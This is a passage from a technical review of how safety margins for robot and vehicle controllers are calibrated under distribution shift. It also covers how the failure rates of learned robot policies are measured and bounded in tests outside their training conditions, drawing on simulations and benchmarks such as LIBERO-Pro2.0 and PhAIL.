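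The next plan will differ, so the next margin has to satisfy

$$r_{j+1} \ge q_j + \kappa\,|r_{j+1} - r_j|.$$

The constant $\kappa$ limits how much farther a pedestrian can stray per unit of change in the margin. It combines how strongly the plan reacts to the margin with how strongly the pedestrian reacts to the plan. When $q_j$ is below $r_j$, the smallest solution is

$$r_{j+1} = \frac{q_j + \kappa r_j}{1+\kappa}.$$

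Suppose the first margin is 2 m, the measured bound is 0.8 m and $\kappa$ is 0.2. The next margin is then $(0.8 + 0.4)/1.2$, or 1 m. The extra 0.2 m covers pedestrians' reaction to a car that passes up to a metre closer. A margin of 0.8 m would not account for that reaction, because the bound was measured on pedestrians who had met only the car using the 2 m margin.

Each round of the simulation had 1,000 runs, and the target was to keep the pedestrian within the margin in at least 90% of them, with 95% confidence. This confidence level requires the 93.9th percentile of the recorded distances instead of the 90th. The margin shrank to about 0.78 units and stayed there, the car's driving cost fell, and the target was met throughout. With recalibration each round but no allowance, almost every pedestrian strayed outside the margin in the early rounds. A margin calibrated only once was about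 0.54 units wide and also failed in nearly every run. Pedestrians who strayed outside the margin were not necessarily hit, because pedestrians in this simulation always move away from the car.

The 95% confidence applies to each update separately. After 19 updates, the union bound guarantees only 5% confidence that all of them were valid. For 95% confidence over the whole series, each update would need about 99.7%.

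In a second simulation, a drone flew among five others. Its margin fell from 8 m to about 1 m, and the drone made better progress towards its goal. No drone collided under any of the methods compared, including those without the allowance, because the other drones had learned to avoid collisions. The proof that the margin settles requires $\kappa$ below 1/3, but this test used 0.6, so the result is only empirical. The margin was the largest of five separate 90% bounds, one per drone. This guarantees that each drone stays within the margin in 90% of runs, but at least one of the five could still stray outside it in up to half of the runs.

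The main difficulty is finding $\kappa$. A bound calculated from the equations of motion grows exponentially with the length of a run. If a small difference can grow by 10% per step, it can grow more than a hundredfold in 50 steps. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues suggest estimating $\kappa$ by trying several margins, which adds another way for the guarantee to fail. They also assume that a small change in the car's plan always causes a small change in the pedestrian's path. A pedestrian at the kerb who either waits or steps out violates this assumption, and this reaction probably matters most.

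### Errors in the model of the machine

The car's plan in that theory is a fixed list of actions. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to controllers that react to the current state. CBF stands for control barrier function, a tool the Segway experiment also used. The margin now covers errors in the learned model of the machine's own motion. The controller has to know the state exactly, so the result doesn't apply directly to partial observation.

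In one example, calibration on safe runs produces a controller that always fails. A system has to keep $x$ at or above zero. According to the model, a positive action raises $x$, but it actually lowers $x$. The old controller always applies an action of −0.3, which raises $x$, so every run is safe. In 90% of these runs, the model error stays below about 1.34. A barrier controller that uses 1.34 as its margin tries to raise $x$ with an action of at least 0.84, which drives $x$ below zero in every run. The larger action also increases the model error, so the calibrated bound never holds for the new controller.

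In a simulated maze with 17 obstacles, they compared three ways of setting the margin. The model error was supposed to stay within it in 90% of runs:

| Margin | Runs with the error within the margin |
|---|---|
| Calibrated once | 66.8% |
| Recalibrated each round | 87.2% |
| Recalibrated, with an allowance for the change | 99.8% |

Only the last method met the target, and it was much more cautious than necessary. All three methods avoided collisions in every run, so the maze results show that the error bounds can fail, but not that the allowance prevents accidents. On a simulated pendulum, the margin calibrated once worked well.

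Another approach avoids $\kappa$ by dividing the possible situations into small regions. In *Chance-Constrained Neural MPC under Uncontrollable Agents via Sequential Convex Programming*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025) predict a pedestrian's path from the current positions and the car's planned actions. They assume that prediction errors have similar distributions throughout a region, whichever controller brought the car there. If the distributions can differ by at most 0.02 in total variation distance, a 95% bound uses the 97th percentile of the errors in that region. Smaller regions need a smaller allowance but contain fewer calibration cases. The guarantee applies to each time step, so the risk adds up over a run. In simulated traffic with several pedestrians, the paper reports success rates above 99.5%.

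### Correcting the error level after each miss

Adaptive conformal inference, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced in 2021, makes no assumption about how conditions change. It produces a prediction set at each step, such as an area that should contain the pedestrian, and then checks whether the set was right. Let $a$ be the target miss rate, $a_t$ the error level used at step $t$, and $e_t$ a number that is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise. The update is

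$$a_{t+1} = a_t + \eta\,(a - e_t),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. A lower level produces a larger set. With a target of 10% and $\eta = 0.05$, a miss lowers the level by 0.045 and a correct set raises it by 0.005, so nine correct sets offset one miss. ConstrainedZero borrowed this rule to adjust its risk threshold.

The long-run bound follows from adding up the updates over $T$ steps:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^T e_t - a = \frac{a_1 - a_{T+1}}{\eta T}.$$

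The level can't drift far. At or below zero, the set contains every possible value, so it can't miss and the level rises. At or above one, the set is empty, so it always misses and the level falls. The level therefore stays between $-\eta$ and $1+\eta$, which gives

$$\left|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^T e_t - a\right| \le \frac{\max(a_1,\, 1-a_1) + \eta}{\eta T}.$$

With a step size of 0.05, a starting level of 0.1 and 1,000 steps, the right-hand side is $0.95/50 = 0.019$. The miss rate is therefore within 1.9 percentage points of the target, however pedestrians react to the car. For a 10% target, this means between 81 and 119 misses. After only 100 steps, the bound is 19 points, which is too loose to be very useful. For a target and starting level of 1%, the miss rate over 1,000 steps could still be as high as 3.1%.

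This limits a long-run average, not the probability that the next prediction misses or the next run fails. The level falls and the set grows only after a miss, which may be too late if the miss causes a crash. Wang and colleagues raise this objection to using the method around pedestrians, whose behaviour can change abruptly when the car's plan does. The correction can also be drastic. If the level starts at 0.1, three misses in a row push it below zero, and the set contains every position for at least the next eight steps. A car that has to avoid the whole set can then only stop, if stopping is still safe.

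The robot also has to find out whether each prediction was right. If its camera never sees the person behind the shelf, the robot doesn't count the miss, and the level keeps rising.

Even with perfect feedback, misses can concentrate where they do the most harm. Suppose a person is near the robot in 50 of 1,000 steps, and the prediction set misses the person every time. If it also misses 50 times elsewhere, the overall miss rate is 10%, as intended, but the miss rate when someone is nearby is 100%.

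## How do learned controllers do in tests outside their training conditions?

Every guarantee for new conditions so far has needed either an assumed limit on the shift or data from the new conditions. Some robotics groups collect this data by running a trained controller in conditions absent from its training and counting its failures.

In *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?*, Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues (2024) tested a robot arm that pours ice from a red cup into a sink. Its controller was trained by behaviour cloning, which means it learned to imitate human demonstrations, and nothing else was on the table in those demonstrations. With extra objects of other colours on the table, the robot failed in 12 of 50 runs. With a second red object in view, it failed in 46 of 50, often because it could not grasp the cup.

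At 95% confidence, these counts give upper bounds on the outage probability of 36% in the first setting and 96.5% near red objects. A user who needs only a 60% success rate could accept the first setting. The Clopper-Pearson lower bound puts the failure rate near red objects at 82% or more, which shows that the robot performs badly there. The upper bound alone would not show this. The paper gives no failure rate for the robot arm under its training conditions, so it's unclear how much of the 24% failure rate in the first setting comes from the extra objects.

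Adding a random number between 0 and 1 to the count of successes gives a slightly tighter lower bound on the success rate than the Clopper-Pearson bound. But two teams that both see 38 successes in 50 runs can then get different lower bounds, anywhere from 64% to 66%, which would be awkward in a safety approval.

When each run has a score instead of a pass or fail, Vincent and colleagues bound the whole distribution of scores at once, using a slightly tighter version of the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality. For 40 runs at 95% confidence, the margin of error is about 0.19, so even if none of the runs scored below some level, up to 19% of future runs might. A bound for that one level, chosen in advance, would be 7.2%. Demonstrating a 5% outage limit with the bound that covers every level takes nearly 600 runs, instead of the 59 needed for a single level.

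The whole-distribution bound was tested only in simulation, on five tasks with changed colours. The effects of these changes would have been hard to predict. Turning a can lime green and the floor beige made one controller much worse, while turning a cube blue hardly affected another. The bounds, each computed from 40 runs, held in 91% to 97% of repeats, close to the intended 95%.

### Moved cameras

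Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies*, tested how moving a robot's camera affects a vision-language-action policy, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. They trained two versions of π0.5, a policy from the company Physical Intelligence, on demonstrations filmed by three cameras at once. The standard version learned to reproduce the demonstrated movement from each image. Training for the other version added a penalty whenever two images of the same moment led to different movements.

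A robot arm then did three tasks with the camera in the three training positions and in three new ones, with ten runs per task and position. The standard version succeeded in 80 of 90 runs from the training positions and in 48 of 90 from the new ones, so its outage rate rose from 11% to 47%. With the penalty, the successes were 79 and 67, which means outage rates of 12% and 26%. The table gives outage rates with 95% intervals:

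| Task | Standard, training positions | Standard, new positions | With penalty, new positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a laptop | 0% (0–11%) | 13% (5–30%) | 0% (0–11%) |
| Putting a battery in a box | 17% (7–34%) | 43% (27–61%) | 23% (12–41%) |
| Taking headphones off a stand | 17% (7–34%) | 83% (66–93%) | 53% (36–70%) |
| All three | 11% (6–19%) | 47% (37–57%) | 26% (18–35%) |

The overall rate of 26% describes none of the three tasks well. After the new training, the robot closed the laptop reliably from all three new positions, but it still failed the headphone task more than half the time. Huang and colleagues attribute many of these failures to the thin headband, which the camera cannot see from some positions. Even for the laptop, 30 runs without a failure show only that the outage probability is at most 9.5%, at 95% confidence.

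Training with three cameras had probably already helped the standard version. In simulation, a policy trained with one fixed camera failed in 9% of runs with the camera in place and in 83% after it moved. Training with many camera positions reduced the failure rate after a move to 20%, and adding the penalty reduced it to 13%. But these test positions came from the same range as the training positions. When the researchers withheld part of the range, the penalty still helped with new directions and distances, but it made the policy worse at a greater camera height. On the real arm, however, the penalty helped most at the higher position.

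The images from the robot's wrist camera were hidden throughout the tests to isolate the effect of moving the other camera. A robot that can use both cameras might cope better.

### Sudden load on a computing service

A data centre has to decide how many copies of a program to run so that it keeps delays and errors within set limits without wasting money on extra copies. In *When Does Deep RL Beat Calibrated Baselines?*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained controllers for this task with six reinforcement learning algorithms and compared them with a simple rule that aims to keep the processors 70% busy. They trained every controller on a simulated load that wanders at random, then tested the controllers on that load and five others.

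The table gives the average number of violations for the rule and for two of the algorithms, PPO and SAC, with the standard deviation over five training repeats:

| Load | Rule | PPO | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wandering (training) | 10.8 | 12.6 ± 12.8 | 1.9 ± 2.5 |
| Random bursts | 30.0 | 13.7 ± 5.6 | 8.1 ± 7.5 |
| One sudden spike | 15.0 | 19.1 ± 17.8 | 18.9 ± 24.6 |

On random bursts, the rule had more than twice as many violations as PPO. On a single spike that tripled the load, it had slightly fewer violations than either algorithm, but results varied between repeats by much more than this difference. According to the paper's abstract, the best learned controllers beat the rule on both patterns, but these averages support that only for the bursts.

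PPO did better on bursts but cost 24% more. A rule that aimed for 50% instead of 70% would also run more copies and might avoid just as many violations for the same money, but Zhang and colleagues tested only the 70% setting.

They argue that the rule works well on new loads because it has no training data to overfit. This is only partly convincing, since the rule's violations nearly tripled from the wandering load to the bursts. Neither the rule nor PPO had any violations on steady, cyclical and slowly rising loads, so a new load is not necessarily harder.

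These violation counts can't be used as outage rates. The paper defines a violation as a step that breaks the limits, and each test had 240 steps, yet one algorithm averaged 989 violations on the rising load. That algorithm always ran a single copy and also performed very badly on the training load, so distribution shift did not cause its poor results.

### Changes before and during a run

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) separates two kinds of shift that most tests mix together or leave out. In its simulations, 22 shifts are in place when a run starts, such as a moved object or a different camera angle. Another 20 begin during the run, for example when an object moves while the robot is reaching for it. The benchmark covers 17 robot policies on eight tabletop tasks. The table gives outage rates for three of them and the average over all 17:

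| Policy | No shift | Shift before the run | Shift during the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VA | 1.5% | 31% | 18% |
| FastWAM | 2.2% | 44% | 30% |
| π0.5 | 6.7% | 33% | 26% |
| Average of 17 | 10.5% | 43% | 37% |

FastWAM fails a third as often as π0.5 without a shift but more often under both kinds of shift, so a team that compared them only in familiar conditions would pick the less robust one.

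Averaging over many shifts hides big differences between them. LingBot-VA failed in 43% of runs when the target container was in a new place from the start, and in 71% when the container moved during the run. Camera changes had the opposite pattern, with failures in 94% of runs when the camera changed beforehand and 39% when it changed during the run, perhaps because the robot had already done part of the task by then.

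Pausing after the change lowered the outage rate by 19 to 28 percentage points for four of the five policies in this test, but made things worse for the fifth. With the pause, π0.5's rate fell to about 7%, close to its rate without any shift. In service, a robot would have to notice the change before it could pause.

Results for single shifts did not predict those for combinations. Cosmos Policy failed in 12.5% of runs under one shift and 0.8% under another, but in 87% under both together. This does not violate the union bound, because two simultaneous shifts create a new distribution. However, all five policies in this test succeeded in only 9% to 13% of runs under the combination. A policy that always succeeded at one of the eight tasks and never at the other seven would have a 12.5% success rate, so the combination may have made most of the tasks practically impossible.

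Extra training on ten demonstrations for each of eight other tasks lowered π0.5's outage rate under five kinds of shift from 52% to 30%. The rate fell from 80% to 4% for obstacles in the robot's path, but only from 92% to 79% for camera changes. The extra training included these kinds of shift but not the tasks used in the test.

### Ten runs per condition

Tests on real robots usually have far fewer runs than these simulations, since someone has to reset the scene and record the result after each run. In *PhAIL*, Arkhangelskiy (2026) surveyed 13 papers on robot policies from 2023 to 2025. They typically used 10 to 20 runs per condition, and none gave confidence intervals. He found one exception outside this group, a Toyota Research Institute study with 50 real runs per condition.

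*HAF-VLA* (Gu, Hou and colleagues, 2026) compares five controllers for humanoid robots on six tasks, with ten runs on real robots for each pairing of controller and task. It reports its main results as averages without uncertainty intervals.

If a robot succeeds in one of ten runs, the 95% interval for its outage probability, the chance that a run fails, is roughly 60% to 98%. Ten successes out of ten are compatible with an outage probability as high as 26%, and twenty out of twenty with 14%. A test of the usual size therefore can't show that a controller meets a 5% or 10% limit, even if every run succeeds.

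Gu and colleagues also give partial credit for each stage of a task that the robot completes. This makes sense for long tasks, but the average score doesn't show the outage rate. An average of 60% could mean that six runs in ten succeeded and the other four achieved nothing, or that every run got 60% of the way and none succeeded.

Small tests also make it hard to compare controllers. Arkhangelskiy calculates that detecting a difference of five percentage points between two success rates takes 600 to 1,500 pairs of runs, so many published rankings of similar controllers are probably due to luck.

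### How long success takes

PhAIL gets more out of each run by recording how long the robot took. A robot arm moves spoons, towels, scissors and batteries from one bin to another, and $T$ is the time it needs for one item. If the robot loses the item or an operator has to stop it for safety, $T$ is infinite. The benchmark estimates the whole curve

$$F(t) = P(T \le t).$$

If time is the cost, $1 - F(d)$ is the outage probability for a time limit $d$, so the curve of $F$ gives the outage rate for every time limit, including those in the tail. The curve levels off below 100% if some attempts never succeed.

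Some attempts are still going when the session ends. PhAIL handles them with the Kaplan-Meier estimator, which medical researchers use for patients who leave a study early. Suppose four of ten attempts succeed within 30 seconds, the session ends for two others at 40 seconds, and two of the remaining four succeed at 60 seconds. The estimator assumes that the two interrupted attempts would have gone like the other four, half of which succeeded. The estimated outage rate at a 60-second limit is then $0.6 \times 0.5$, or 30%, whereas counting the interrupted attempts as failures would give 40%. The assumption is reasonable for a robot that is just slow, but too optimistic for one that keeps repeating the same mistake.

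Arkhangelskiy ran four policies for about 600 sessions in total, and human operators controlled the same arm in another 396. With a 30-second time limit, the three best policies had outage rates of 49% (GR00T, from NVIDIA), 53% (π0.5) and 56% (ACT).

PhAIL's headline score is the human operators' average time divided by the policy's, with any time above 240 seconds counted as 240. π0.5 scored 13.8% (95% interval 12.2–15.7%) and GR00T 13.3% (12.0–15.2%), so both took about seven times as long as the human operators on average. Because the score uses means, it can hide the tail of very slow or failed attempts. A robot that always takes 33 seconds gets the same score as one that takes 10 seconds in 90% of attempts and never finishes the rest. With a 60-second limit, the first robot has no outages and the second has outages in 10% of attempts.

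The best policy also depends on the measure. GR00T leads at the 30-second limit, π0.5 leads on the headline score, and ACT is the most likely to beat a human's time. The rankings differ because the curves cross. An operator with a fixed time limit only needs to compare the curves at that limit.

To compare two policies, PhAIL measures the largest vertical gap between their curves for each object and averages the gaps. With 25 sessions per object, this test detected the difference between GR00T and ACT at least 80% of the time. Comparing success rates at 30 or 60 seconds didn't reach that level even with 30 sessions. But a gap shows only that the curves differ somewhere, possibly far from the operator's time limit.

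PhAIL produced an example of distribution shift, although it was not designed to test for it, since all four objects appeared in training. GR00T's completion rate differed by 22 percentage points depending on whether the camera and the bin were on the same side, which is more than the gap between the leading policies. Arkhangelskiy works for Positronic Robotics, whose software ran all the tests, but he published the video and data of every run.

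### Adding simulated runs

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, replace some of the real runs with simulated ones. They do $n$ real runs, repeat each in a simulator with the same object and starting position, and add $N$ runs in the simulator alone. If $Y_i$ is a real score and $f_i$ a simulated one, the estimate of the real average is

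$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{n+N}\sum_{i=1}^{n+N} f_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (Y_i - f_i).$$

The second term corrects the simulator's average error. If the simulated success rate is 72% overall, and the simulator overestimates success by ten percentage points on the paired runs, the estimate is 62%. The confidence interval remains valid even if the simulator is poor, as long as the real and simulated cases come from the same distribution of objects and positions.

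One test had a controller that was trained to put a tomato on a plate handle other objects instead. Adding simulated tests of 700 more objects to real tests of 60 narrowed the 90% confidence interval for the average score from a width of 0.187 to 0.16. Across two controllers, combining real and simulated tests reduced the number of real tests needed by 20 to 25%. More simulation would not have helped much, because the 60 paired real and simulated results limit how precisely the correction for simulation error can be estimated.

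The saving depends on whether the simulator predicts which cases go badly. If real and simulated scores each have variance $\sigma^2$ and their correlation is $\rho$, their difference has variance $2(1-\rho)\sigma^2$. This is smaller than $\sigma^2$ only if $\rho$ is above 0.5. The method helped in the experiments with correlations of 0.72 and 0.59 but gave no benefit in one with a correlation of about −0.05.

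Badithela and colleagues estimate only averages, so their results don't describe the tails. Their method could bound an outage probability for one chosen threshold, since that probability is the mean of a pass-or-fail score. But single pass-or-fail results match less well between simulation and reality than averaged scores do, which would reduce the saving. An interval 16 percentage points wide is also far too imprecise for a 5% limit.

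### Chosen test conditions

A confidence interval in these tests accounts for chance variation between runs, but not for the choice of test conditions. Researchers picked the second red object, the new camera positions and the 42 kinds of shift in *LIBERO-Pro2.0* rather than sampling them at random from what a robot will meet in service. Badithela and colleagues come closest to random sampling, but their population is a collection of about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, which they treat as the real distribution.

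In the camera test, the standard version's outage rates from the three new positions were 33%, 43% and 63%. The interval of 37% to 57% for all 90 runs applies to an equal mixture of those three positions. The researchers tested only three new positions and didn't choose them at random, so the interval doesn't apply to camera positions in general.

A controller's overall failure rate depends on how often a shift occurs as well as on its effect. If the camera is out of place in 2% of runs, and the new positions and tasks resemble those in the test, the standard version's outage rate is $0.98 \times 11.1\% + 0.02 \times 46.7\%$, or 11.8%. If the camera stays in a new position permanently, the rate is 47%. Benchmark averages likewise depend on how many shifts of each kind the designers included. Under shifts introduced before the run, π0.5 fails in 7% of runs with a reworded instruction and in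 99% with one kind of fault in carrying out its movements, and its average failure rate is 33%.

Hand-picked test conditions are still useful for finding weaknesses. The ice-pouring robot's 46 failures are reason enough to keep it away from other red objects, even if such objects are rare in service. To estimate the failure rate at a particular site, an operator would have to know how often each condition occurs there, or draw the test conditions at random from those the robot will face.
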